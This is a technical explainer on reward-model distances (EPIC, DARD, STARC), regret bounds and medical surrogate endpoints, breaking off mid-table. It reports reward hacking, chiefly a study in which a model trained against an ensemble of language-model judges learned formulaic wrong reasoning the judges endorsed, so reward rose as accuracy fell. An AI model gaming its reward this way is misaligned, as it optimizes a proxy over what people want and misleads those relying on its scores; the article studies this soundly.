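# When agreement between reward models predicts agreement in optimized behavior

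## What is being predicted, and from what?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to get a high score. The reward function is the rule that assigns the score. This rule is easy to write for a board game, but nobody knows how to write one for "answer people's questions well", so the developers of language models train a second model, called a reward model, on human judgments to do the scoring. Flaws in the reward model can end up in the behavior of any system trained on it.

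Developers therefore want to know whether a reward model is any good before they build on it. They can train a system on the reward model and observe what the system does. They can also use less compute by scoring the same behavior with both the reward model and a reward function they trust, then measuring how closely the scores match. This measurement is useful to the extent that it predicts what training a system would have shown.

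### The vocabulary of reward learning

An exchange from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to language model answers, can illustrate most of the terms. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses it as a running example. A user asks who the South African president is. One language model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a current source. The user prefers the second answer.

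The policy is whatever acts. Here it is the language model, or more exactly the probability that it produces each possible answer to the question. The return is the total reward over an episode of behavior. For a robot, that is a sum over many steps, usually with later steps counting for a little less. In chatbot training, an episode is normally one question and one answer, so the return is just the reward of that answer (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title as the survey).

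The true reward is the reward function that expresses what people actually want. Regret is the amount of true reward lost by optimizing some other reward function in its place. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\hat R$ for the learned one, $\pi_R$ and $\pi_{\hat R}$ for the policies optimized on each, and $G_R(\pi)$ for the average return of a policy as the true reward counts it. Then

$$\text{regret} = G_R(\pi_R) - G_R(\pi_{\hat R}).$$

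If training on the true reward would give answers with an average true reward of 0.9, and training on the reward model gives answers with an average true reward of 0.6, the regret is 0.3. The calculation doesn't use the reward model's scores for the policy trained on it.

For chat answers nobody has the true reward in hand, which is why developers learn a stand-in from comparisons like the one above. The usual recipe assumes that the chance of a person picking one answer over another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores:

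$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

A reward model that scores the Ramaphosa answer two points above the Zuma answer predicts that 88% of people would choose it. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until such predictions match the recorded choices as well as possible. Since only differences between scores matter, adding a hundred points to every score changes no prediction. Two reward models can therefore assign very different scores and still be equivalent in practice, so reward distances have to remove constant offsets before comparing models.

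In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect human comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model. Policy gradient methods are standard for the last step. The language model writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. This repeats over thousands of batches or more. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and a smaller penalty lets the optimizer change the model more to increase reward.

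Best-of-n selection needs no further training. The language model generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. With n = 2, the selected answer stays close to what the model would have produced anyway, but with n = 1,000 it can be very unusual. Optimization strength is how far training or selection has moved the policy from where it began.

Reward models are usually evaluated by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that a person (or the true reward) prefers. When a comparison lists several rejected answers, the preferred one has to outscore all of them. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes ranking accuracy as the primary metric for reward models in RLHF, and says it is popular because it needs only human preference labels, with no access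 to the true reward. It is also coarse, since a reward model gets the same credit whether it scores the Zuma answer slightly or far below the Ramaphosa answer.

### Why not just train the policy?

The usual way to test a learned reward has been to train a policy on it and observe the policy's behavior. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the "rollout method" (a rollout is a recorded stretch of the policy's behavior) and raise three objections to it.

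The first is the compute that training requires. Lambert reports that the developers of the open language model Olmo 3 continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. That run drew its rewards from automatic checks of correctness, so it is only a guide to the compute a reward model run of that size would need. The figure also covers only one run, and Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can easily take ten to a hundred times the compute of the final few runs. A team with twenty candidate reward models will not train twenty full-sized policies to choose between them. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, gives this saving as the purpose of such benchmarks, since a good one should predict downstream performance and let developers skip the full experiments.

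The second complaint is about false negatives. A reward may match what the user wants, but if the training algorithm fails to optimize it, the resulting bad policy counts against the reward. In their survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) similarly note that measures of policy performance are sensitive to the choice of algorithm and to randomness in the environment.

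Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with a single question and exact gradients, that training on the true reward can stall near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. In the simplest case, policy gradient training pushes an answer up at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Suppose the average reward is 0.2. An excellent answer with reward 1 and probability 0.001 gets a push of 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008. A mediocre answer with reward 0.5 and probability 0.3 gets a push of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, more than a hundred times as large. Probability therefore concentrates on the mediocre answer first, and anyone who stops training at that point and inspects the policy will wrongly conclude that the reward function is poor.

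The third complaint, the false positive, seems the most serious for safety because the test passes a reward that it should have failed. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the reward model has learned to rank them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, so watching it during training cannot reveal the mistake. If A is no longer reachable at deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

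Directly comparing the two reward functions can reveal this error before deployment. Of the three pairs of states, the learned reward ranks two correctly (A over B, A over C) and one incorrectly (B over C), for a ranking accuracy of 67%. But the comparison reveals the error only if it includes the pair B and C. If every pair in the test set involves A, the same faulty reward model scores 100%. The errors a direct comparison can detect depend on its coverage distribution, meaning which situations it includes and how often each appears, much as the errors a comparison of optimized behavior can detect depend on the training environment.

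The example also shows a limit of treating a trained policy as the gold standard. A rollout shows only what one policy did in one environment after one training run. Using it to judge how the agent will behave elsewhere is also a prediction. A claim that a reward distance "predicts behavior" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the environment, the training method and the optimization strength.

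### Two things that agreement can mean

The claim that agreement between reward functions predicts behavior comes in two versions, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

One version of the claim is only that two learned reward models that agree will yield similar policies. This can be true without helping the user. For example, two reward models that have both learned the ranking A, C, B agree perfectly and produce the same policy as each other, both before and after A disappears. Once A is gone, both policies end up in C, and the user is no better off for their agreement.

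The other version is that a reward model close to the true reward will yield a good policy, meaning one with low regret. This is the claim developers care about, but it is harder to test because it requires a comparison with the true reward. Experimenters usually use a stand-in, often a larger or better-trained "gold" reward model, and treat its scores as the truth. This is reasonable, but such an experiment compares two learned models, so its results bear on what people want only to the extent that the gold model's scores reflect it.

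Where no true reward is available, Gleave and colleagues suggested treating agreement among reward models as evidence that they are right. They proposed grouping models trained by different techniques or on different data, and argued that the larger a group of agreeing models is, the more likely its members are to be right, because several separate methods have reached the same result. This argument holds only if the models reached that result independently.

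Reward models often share errors because developers tend to build them from the same pretrained language models and on related preference data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) analyzes how this affects a policy trained on the average score of an ensemble of reward models. If the models' average error is zero, then as the number n of models grows, the policy's true reward approaches the best attainable under the same training penalty, with a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the models share a bias, the policy still converges, but to one fitted to that bias. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the errors in a similar way. The part on which the judges differ cancels in the average. An error that adds the same amount to every answer to a question is harmless because it cannot change which answer scores highest. Selection can still exploit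 the error that the judges share and that varies from answer to answer, however many judges there are.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, observed something like this. They trained a small language model on grade-school mathematics problems without giving it the right answers. The reward was the average log-probability that four language models (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo) assigned to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose at first, but with extended training it fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found formulaic patterns of reasoning that led to wrong answers but that most of the judges endorsed. The judges came from four different model families, so a shared base model can't be the whole explanation. In related runs with a single judge, showing the judge the correct answer on just 1% of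 the training problems prevented most of the collapse, which suggests that a small amount of ground truth can prevent a failure that a panel of judges did not.

So the first claim does not imply the second. The second is also difficult because the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect. Shang and colleagues show, in their simplified setting, that wrong scores on answers the policy almost never produces have a negligible effect on training. They also show that some errors help. If a reward model wrongly gives a low score to the so-so answer in the calculation above, it removes the trap, and the policy can reach the excellent answer sooner than it would have on the true reward. The less accurate of two reward models can therefore produce the better policy for a fixed amount of training.

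### Surrogate and true endpoints

Medicine has faced a similar problem for decades. A trial of a heart drug would ideally count heart attacks and deaths, but these take years to accumulate, while a blood test shows within weeks whether the drug has lowered cholesterol. Heart attacks and deaths are the true endpoint, the outcome that matters. Cholesterol is a surrogate endpoint, which researchers measure instead because it is quicker or cheaper to obtain. The cholesterol drug simvastatin was on the market for five years before its makers could present proof that it reduced cardiovascular disease, and then only in patients who already had the disease. The surrogate had correctly predicted a benefit in that case, but other drugs have improved a surrogate and harmed patients.

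To judge a drug by its effect on cholesterol, a doctor needs to know whether that effect predicts the drug's effect on heart attacks. It isn't enough that people with high cholesterol have more heart attacks, because a measurement can track a disease closely from patient to patient without predicting how a drug will change the disease.

Carried over to reward learning, the behavior of the trained policy is the true endpoint, and the candidate surrogate is a reward-distance score, meaning any number that compares two reward functions without training a policy. Ranking accuracy is one such score. (The word "surrogate" also turns up in this field in another sense. Liu and colleagues call the reward model a "surrogate objective", since the policy trains on it in place of real human judgments. That is a stand-in for what people want, whereas a reward-distance score is a stand-in for the result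 of an experiment.)

The two fields also use the same measure of failure. *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) considers rules that choose a treatment for each patient, which are effectively policies. It defines "surrogate regret" as the expected loss in the real outcome from using the rule that is best for the surrogate instead of the rule that is best for the outcome. If the surrogate is the learned reward and the outcome is the true reward, this is the regret defined above.

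Some AI developers have begun to hold their own tests to the medical standard. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), of the streaming company Spotify, asks when a team may release a change to an AI product based on an offline evaluation, without a randomized test on live users. He argues that the team needs to know whether changes in the evaluation score predict changes in user behavior, which agreement between the evaluation and human judgment doesn't establish. He tried his method on 183 past interventions from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of randomized headline tests. The interventions' effects on the evaluation score were only weakly related to their effects on user behavior, even though both had been measured precisely, and his decision rule required a live test for all 183.

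Similarly, a developer with a new reward model may have a low reward-distance score or a high ranking accuracy but no trained policy yet. Before the score can replace the training run, someone must show that scores for earlier reward models predicted the behavior of the policies trained on them closely enough to act on. They must also show that this relation will hold for the new reward model, with the training method and optimization strength the developer plans to use.

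## How is the distance between two reward functions measured, and what does it guarantee?

The L2 distance between two reward functions is the square root of their average squared difference over a large set of situations. It doesn't reliably show whether the functions rank policies similarly, and *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives two simple examples. Multiplying every reward by a thousand can produce an enormous L2 distance from the original function without changing the ranking of policies. Shrinking all of a function's rewards almost to zero makes its L2 distance from its own negative tiny, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

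A useful distance has to ignore changes to the reward that don't affect behavior, such as multiplying it by a positive number or applying potential shaping. Potential shaping is the less obvious of the two, and most of the mathematics below is needed to handle it.

### Potential shaping

In reinforcement learning, behavior is a sequence of transitions. In each transition, the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$ and moves to a new state $s'$, and the reward function assigns that step a number $R(s,a,s')$. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1.

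Potential shaping gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Designers use shaping to speed up training, for instance by rewarding a robot a little for each step toward its goal. Since $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, shaping can change every number in the reward function, but it doesn't change which policies are best because the shaping terms cancel along the way. In the first two steps the agent collects $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and then $\gamma\,(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1))$, and the two $\Phi(s_1)$ terms cancel. After $T$ steps only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ is left. The first term goes to zero as $T$ grows, and $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on where the agent started, which no policy controls. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount.

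Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999, along with a converse. Any other additive change will, for some reward function and some environment, replace the best policies with entirely different ones. So shaping is the only additive change that a distance can safely ignore without knowing anything about the environment. (Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case, with a potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$ everywhere.)

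For a chatbot, shaping adds the same number to the score of every answer to a question, with a different number for each question. This is the harmless error from the discussion of ensembles, but it can still distort a simple correlation between reward models. Two reward models that both score all answers about cooking ten points above all answers about tax law will correlate strongly over a mixed set of questions, even if they disagree about every pair of answers to the same question. Ranking accuracy avoids this problem when it only compares answers to the same question.

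### EPIC: remove the shaping, then correlate

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It has two steps. The first puts each reward function into a canonical form, so that all shaped versions of the same function come out identical:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

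Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states, chosen independently of each other, and $A$ is a random action. The formula is easier to read with an abbreviation. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for leaving state $s$ by a random action to a random destination, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over all states. Then

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m.$$

So the canonical form is a shaped version of $R$, with a potential computed from $R$. If someone has raised the potential of $s$ by 5, every reward for leaving $s$ is 5 lower, so $m(s)$ is also 5 lower, and subtracting it adds the 5 back. The same cancellation happens at $s'$.

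Suppose an agent chooses at each step whether to be in the hall or the kitchen next, and earns 1 whenever it picks the kitchen. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and shape the reward with a potential of 0 for the hall and 10 for the kitchen.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
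| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The move from hall to kitchen ends up with the same value under the shaped reward as under the original, even though the shaped column looks like a different task because staying in the kitchen now gives no reward. The shaped column's average reward is 5 for leaving the hall, −5 for leaving the kitchen, and 0 overall, so the move becomes 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 = 0.5.

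The second step takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards, over transitions sampled from the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Correlation ignores positive rescaling, so this takes care of the thousandfold multiplication as well.

| Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.071 |
| 0.9 | 0.224 |
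| 0 | 0.707 |
| −1 | 1 |

When two reward functions are almost perfectly correlated, small differences in correlation change the distance substantially. At a correlation of 0.99, the distance is already 7% of its maximum. Cutting the distance by a factor of ten requires a correlation a hundred times closer to 1.

The square root makes the EPIC distance equal to half the L2 distance between the canonical rewards, once each is rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. EPIC therefore obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two reward functions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. This makes it a pseudometric, meaning a distance that can be 0 between two different functions. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to evaluate. A benchmark's builders can fit a stand-in once, with a distance of at most $\epsilon$ from the true reward,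 and compare every candidate with the stand-in. Each candidate's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus $\epsilon$.

Without the first step, the original and shaped rewards for the hall and kitchen have a correlation of 0.71, which gives a distance of 0.38 even though the same behavior is optimal under both. Correlating the returns of whole episodes has the same problem if episodes start in different states, because shaping adds a different amount for each starting state. Gleave and colleagues tried this on a simulated agent that moves along a line. They measured a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards using the correlation of returns, and less than 0.001 using EPIC.

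"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" also compares four reward functions on a three-by-three grid. Sparse and Dense look very different, but Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse, so the EPIC distance between them is 0. Path and Cliff have the same best policy if every move succeeds, which is to walk along the middle row. A developer who trained a policy on each and watched them would conclude that the rewards are equivalent. But Cliff has a penalty of 4 next to that row. On a slippery grid, where the agent sometimes moves in the wrong direction, the best policy for Cliff takes the top row and accepts a penalty of 1 to stay away from the larger one. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

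Computing these distances is much faster than training policies. For 25 comparisons on the agent that moves along a line, a quick version of EPIC took 17 seconds, while training policies on the same rewards took over four hours.

### DARD: only compare what can happen

EPIC needs no knowledge of the environment because it averages over all combinations of states, including those that no action connects. This is useful if the environment may change after deployment, since transitions that are impossible now may become possible, but it is a problem for learned reward functions. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A reward model has seen nothing like this in training, so its score for the transition is arbitrary, but EPIC still includes such scores in its averages.

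Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, keeps the Pearson step and changes the averages:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

This is almost the same as EPIC's formula, but $S'$ is now a state that the agent could reach from $s$, and $S''$ one that it could reach from $s'$, according to a model of the environment. Shaping still cancels. The last term is a compromise because the jump from $S'$ to $S''$ may not be possible, but it is still much more realistic than a jump between two random states.

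Wulfe and colleagues showed the difference with a reward function that equals a shaped version of the true reward on every possible transition and returns random noise on impossible ones. It is a perfect reward function as long as the environment stays the same. In a task where the agent dodges bouncing balls, its DARD distance from the true reward was 0 and its EPIC distance was 0.64, close to the 0.71 between two unrelated functions.

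DARD has its own limitations. It assumes that the environment will behave in deployment as it does in the model, so the measured distance can be misleading if a previously impossible transition becomes possible. It also works badly where all the transitions available from a state earn nearly the same reward, as when a robot moves toward a goal in very short time steps, because subtracting the local average leaves little but noise to correlate. DARD also has no regret bound. Skalse and colleagues point out that $C_T(R)$ is not in general a shaped version of $R$, because its last term depends on $s$ and $s'$ jointly. It's therefore unclear whether the transformed reward ranks policies in the same order as the original.

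Both methods also assume that many transitions have been sampled. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) illustrates the problem with a ten-by-ten grid. The grid has 100 states and so at least 10,000 possible transitions, but an agent that can only step to a neighboring cell will experience fewer than 400. If the rewards for the other transitions are unknown, the averages in EPIC's formula are computed from a small, unrepresentative sample, and the shaping no longer cancels exactly. The paper's own distance adds more averages to the canonical form to address this.

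### STARC: three parts, one environment

Skalse and colleagues first ask which changes to a reward function leave its ranking of all policies the same in a given environment. Rescaling, shaping, and S′-redistribution all do. S′-redistribution moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average reward for each state and action the same. For example, if an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, a reward of 1 for X and 0 for Y has the same average as 0.5 for each. Two reward functions rank all policies identically in an environment if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

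A STARC metric (for Standardised Reward Comparison) removes all three. It has three parts, and each allows some choice.

*Canonicalization* is a linear map $c$ that sends all reward functions that differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution to the same representative. One example, which the authors call Value-Adjusted Levelling, is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

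where $S'$ is a next state that the environment produces, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that some fixed policy $\pi$ (a random one will do) earns from $s$ onward. In words, it is how much better the agent does by taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$ than by following $\pi$ all along. This is the advantage from policy gradient training, with a longer horizon. For the hall and kitchen, with a coin flip as the fixed policy, it gives the same 0.5 and −0.5 as EPIC.

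*Normalization* divides the result by its size $n(c(R))$, which removes differences in scale. The size can be the L2 norm, or the gap between the best and worst returns any policy can get.

*Distance* is then any ordinary distance between the two standardized rewards, such as L2 again.

The distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way in that environment. A policy can be described by a list of numbers, one for each transition, giving how often the policy makes that transition, with later steps counting for less. The policy's return is the sum, over all transitions, of this frequency times the reward. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of these lists, and policies further along it have higher returns. A STARC metric measures, up to constant factors, the angle between two such directions.

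This approach requires $V^\pi$, the value function of a fixed policy. It can be calculated exactly in small environments, but in large ones a neural network has to estimate it. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this brings back some of the computation that comparing rewards directly was supposed to avoid. The objection seems fair, though evaluating a fixed policy takes less computation than training one. Imprecise estimates are a more worrying problem. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it as 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, when the correct answer was 0. The error probably arose because sampling noise can only add to a sum of absolute differences. The estimated distances still put their four test rewards in the expected order, but errors this large make a guarantee that depends on the size of the distance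 of little use.

### EPIC's regret bound

What does a small distance promise? Gleave and colleagues proved an upper limit on regret. In the notation used earlier, with $R$ for the true reward, $\hat R$ for the learned one and finitely many states and actions,

$$G_R(\pi_R) - G_R(\pi_{\hat R}) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

$\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of a reward, measured as its root mean square over the coverage distribution. $K$ measures how well that distribution covers what optimized policies do. It must be large enough that neither optimal policy, at any step, makes any transition more than $K$ times as often as the transition occurs in the coverage distribution. If an optimal policy ever makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no such $K$ exists and there is no bound. A reward called Mirage was designed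 to exploit weak coverage of this kind.

The proof is short enough to follow, and it shows where the 16 comes from.

1. Let $\delta$ be the average gap between the two standardized rewards over the coverage distribution. A policy can run into the worst gaps more often than average, but at most $K$ times as often, so its average gap per step is at most $K\delta$. Adding up discounted steps multiplies this by $1/(1-\gamma)$. That is the most by which the two rewards can disagree about the return of either optimal policy.
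2. Regret can be twice as large, since $\hat R$ may overstate the return of its own best policy and understate the return of the policy that is really best.
3. The gap $\delta$ is at most twice the EPIC distance, because that distance is half of an L2 distance and an average gap never exceeds the L2 one.
4. Going back from standardized to original rewards multiplies everything by the size of the canonical reward, which is at most $4\lVert R\rVert_2$.

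Two times two times four is 16. In any environment where $K$ is finite, regret is guaranteed to go to 0 as the distance goes to 0.

The trouble is the size of the constants. Take an environment with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, the size that Skalse and colleagues used for their random test environments. Let every reward be plus or minus 1, so that $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is 1. With uniform coverage, each of the 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 transitions has a probability of 1/4,096. An optimal policy might make one of them with certainty, so the worst-case $K$ is 4,096. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 20. The bound is then

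$$16 \times 4{,}096 \times 1 \times 20 \times D_{\text{EPIC}} = 1{,}310{,}720 \times D_{\text{EPIC}}.$$

No policy in this environment can earn more than 20 or less than −20, so regret can't exceed 40 with any reward model. The theorem's bound is lower than 40 only when the distance is below 40/1,310,720, or about 0.00003, which requires a correlation above 0.999999998. At a correlation of 0.99, the theorem guarantees only that regret is below roughly 93,000.

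The bound is tightest when the coverage distribution resembles what the two optimal policies do, but finding that out requires training them, which the distance was supposed to avoid. Gleave and colleagues suggest at least leaving out transitions that are unlikely or impossible. However, EPIC's first step still averages over independent states, and Skalse and colleagues note that some of EPIC's theoretical results fail when the two steps use different distributions. Even if $K$ were 1, its smallest possible value, the bound would be 320 times the distance and would become informative only at a correlation of about 0.97.

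Uniform coverage of all possible texts isn't feasible for language models, so the natural coverage distribution is the starting model's output distribution. If the starting model gives an answer with probability $p$, that answer appears among $n$ draws with probability at most $np$. Best-of-n selection therefore can't make any answer more than $n$ times as common as it was under the starting model, and the first two steps of the proof hold with $K = n$. The guarantee is nearly as strong as possible at n = 2 and 500 times weaker at n = 1,000. Policy gradient training without a penalty for drift has no such limit on $K$, because it can make an answer common even if the starting model almost never gave it.

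### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues ask for a different kind of guarantee. They call a distance $d$ sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, for any two reward functions and any two policies with $G_{\hat R}(\pi_2) \ge G_{\hat R}(\pi_1)$,

$$G_R(\pi_1) - G_R(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \big(\max_\pi G_R(\pi) - \min_\pi G_R(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R,\hat R).$$

The condition covers any move from one policy to another that the learned reward scores at least as highly. This includes the move from the best policy under the true reward to the best policy under $\hat R$, and every partial improvement on the way. Partial improvements matter because nobody trains a real policy all the way to the optimum. The limit on the right is a fraction of the range between the best and worst available returns. Soundness means no false positives, so if the distance is small enough, a change that looks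 like an improvement under the learned reward cannot reduce the true reward by much.

Conversely, a distance is complete if there is a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two reward functions, *some* pair of policies meets the same condition with a loss of at least $L$ times the range times the distance. This rules out false negatives, where the distance is large although no optimization could do much harm.

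Every STARC metric is both sound and complete. If two distances have both properties, each is at most a constant multiple of the other. The blog post *STARC* (Skalse, 2025) concludes that nobody can improve on these metrics without giving up one of the properties.

That is mathematically correct, but two metrics that agree "up to constant factors" can still differ widely. The theorems prove that $U$ and $L$ exist for each environment, not that they are close together. Agreement up to a factor also doesn't preserve order. If one STARC metric puts two reward models at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 from the true reward, another could put them at 0.3 and 0.2 and still be consistent with the theorems. A developer choosing between the two models would then pick a different one depending on the metric, even though both metrics have the same guarantees.

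EPIC is not sound in this sense in any environment. The proof takes a reward function and its negative, which rank policies in opposite orders, scales both down, and adds the same large component to each. This component is an S′-redistribution, so it doesn't change any policy's return. EPIC doesn't remove it, so the EPIC distance between the two functions is close to zero.

In an example with two states, heads and tails, a fair coin decides where the agent lands, whatever it does. The true reward is 1 for heads and −1 for tails, plus 0.01 if the agent chose the action "left" and minus 0.01 if it chose "right". The learned reward is the same except that it adds 0.01 for "right" and subtracts 0.01 for "left". With uniform coverage, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is 0.01. But the agent can't influence the coin, so only its choice between left and right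 changes its expected reward. The best policy for the learned reward always goes right, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. A STARC metric gives the maximum distance because it averages over the coin first, which leaves two rewards that are exact opposites.

This is consistent with EPIC's regret bound because the bound and soundness compare regret with different quantities. With a discount factor of 0.95, always going left earns 0.2 and always going right earns −0.2, so regret is 0.4. EPIC's bound, with $K$ at its worst-case value of 8, allows 25.6. It compares regret with the size of the rewards, which is about 1 per step here, and 0.4 is small by that standard. Soundness compares regret with the range of returns that policies can achieve, which is also 0.4, so the regret is as large as it can be.

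Skalse and colleagues argue that distance should be measured relative to the range of reward the agent can achieve, because what matters is how much of the available reward it loses. This is hard to dispute for a fixed environment, but the environment may change in deployment. If "left" now always leads to heads and "right" to tails, the true reward gives 1.01 for left and −1.01 for right, while the learned reward gives 0.99 and −0.99. Both favor left, so regret is zero and EPIC's distance of 0.01 describes the difference well. The STARC distance for the old environment would still be large, even though the learned reward does no harm in the new one. Recomputing STARC for the new environment requires knowing what that environment is.

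### What a bound leaves open

EPIC gives no lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues argue that no distance meant to hold in arbitrary environments can give one. If an environment moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, and rewards depend only on the states, all policies have the same expected return. Regret is then zero for every pair of reward functions, however different. The argument does not apply to STARC metrics, because each is defined for a single environment. In the random-state environment, canonicalization turns every reward function that depends only on the states into zero, so the distances between them are also zero.

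EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two reward functions that rank policies identically in every environment. Suppose that both give reward only for one action in one state. One gives 1 if the agent then stays in that state and 0.1 if it moves on, and the other swaps these amounts. In any environment, both rank policies by how often they take that action in that state, but the EPIC distance between them is above zero.

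Even where both bounds hold, they concern the worst case. Completeness guarantees that some pair of policies would have regret in proportion to the distance, but training may never come near that pair. The policy a developer ends up with could therefore have any regret between zero and the upper limit for a given distance. For example, the EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27 whether or not the grid is slippery. Optimizing one instead of the other causes no regret if moves always succeed, but it sends the agent along the edge of the drop if they often fail.

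If two reward models are at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 from the true reward, the theorems give the first a smaller upper bound on regret, but the second could still train the better policy. Which model is more likely to do so depends on the errors reward models tend to make and on which policies training produces, and the worst-case proofs account for neither. In Skalse and colleagues' experiments on random environments, distance and regret had a correlation that the bounds do not imply, about 0.8 for EPIC and DARD and somewhat higher for the best STARC metrics.

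## When can a surrogate replace the true outcome within one trial?

A correlation of 0.8 between distance and regret is encouraging, but it may not be enough to justify using distance in place of regret. In the 1980s, some medical researchers defined a surrogate endpoint as a measurement that correlates well enough with the outcome of interest. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed a stricter standard, that a surrogate should let researchers find out whether a treatment affects that outcome without measuring the outcome itself.

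### Prentice's definition and criteria

A clinical trial assigns patients at random to a treatment or a placebo, then tests the null hypothesis that the treatment makes no difference. Under Prentice's definition, a measurement is a surrogate if a test of this hypothesis on the surrogate is also a valid test of it on the true endpoint. Write $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the true endpoint. Then

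$$P(S \mid Z) = P(S) \iff P(T \mid Z) = P(T).$$

Under Prentice's definition, a treatment changes the surrogate if and only if it changes the true outcome. The two effects don't have to be similar in size or even go in the same direction. Prentice considered requiring quantitative information too, but thought a yes-or-no criterion would be much easier to apply.

Whether a measure is a surrogate also depends on which treatments the trial compares. Blood pressure may be a surrogate for heart disease when the trial compares drugs for high blood pressure, but probably not when it compares drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, the usefulness of a reward distance depends on the training method.

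To make the definition testable, Prentice proposed criteria that researchers can check in a trial that measures both endpoints. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, list four. The treatment must affect the surrogate, the treatment must affect the true endpoint, and the surrogate must predict the true endpoint. The fourth is the main one:

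$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

In words, once you know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help you predict the outcome. For reward models, this would mean that once you know a model's reward-distance score, nothing else about the model helps you predict how good the policy trained on it will be.

Suppose a trial gives a placebo and two cholesterol drugs to 1,000 patients each. A year later, each patient's cholesterol is either low or high. The table shows how many patients later have a heart attack.

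| Cholesterol after a year | Placebo | Drug without side effects | Drug with a side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 200 (5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) | 66 of 600 (11%) |
| High | 160 of 800 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 104 of 400 (26%) |
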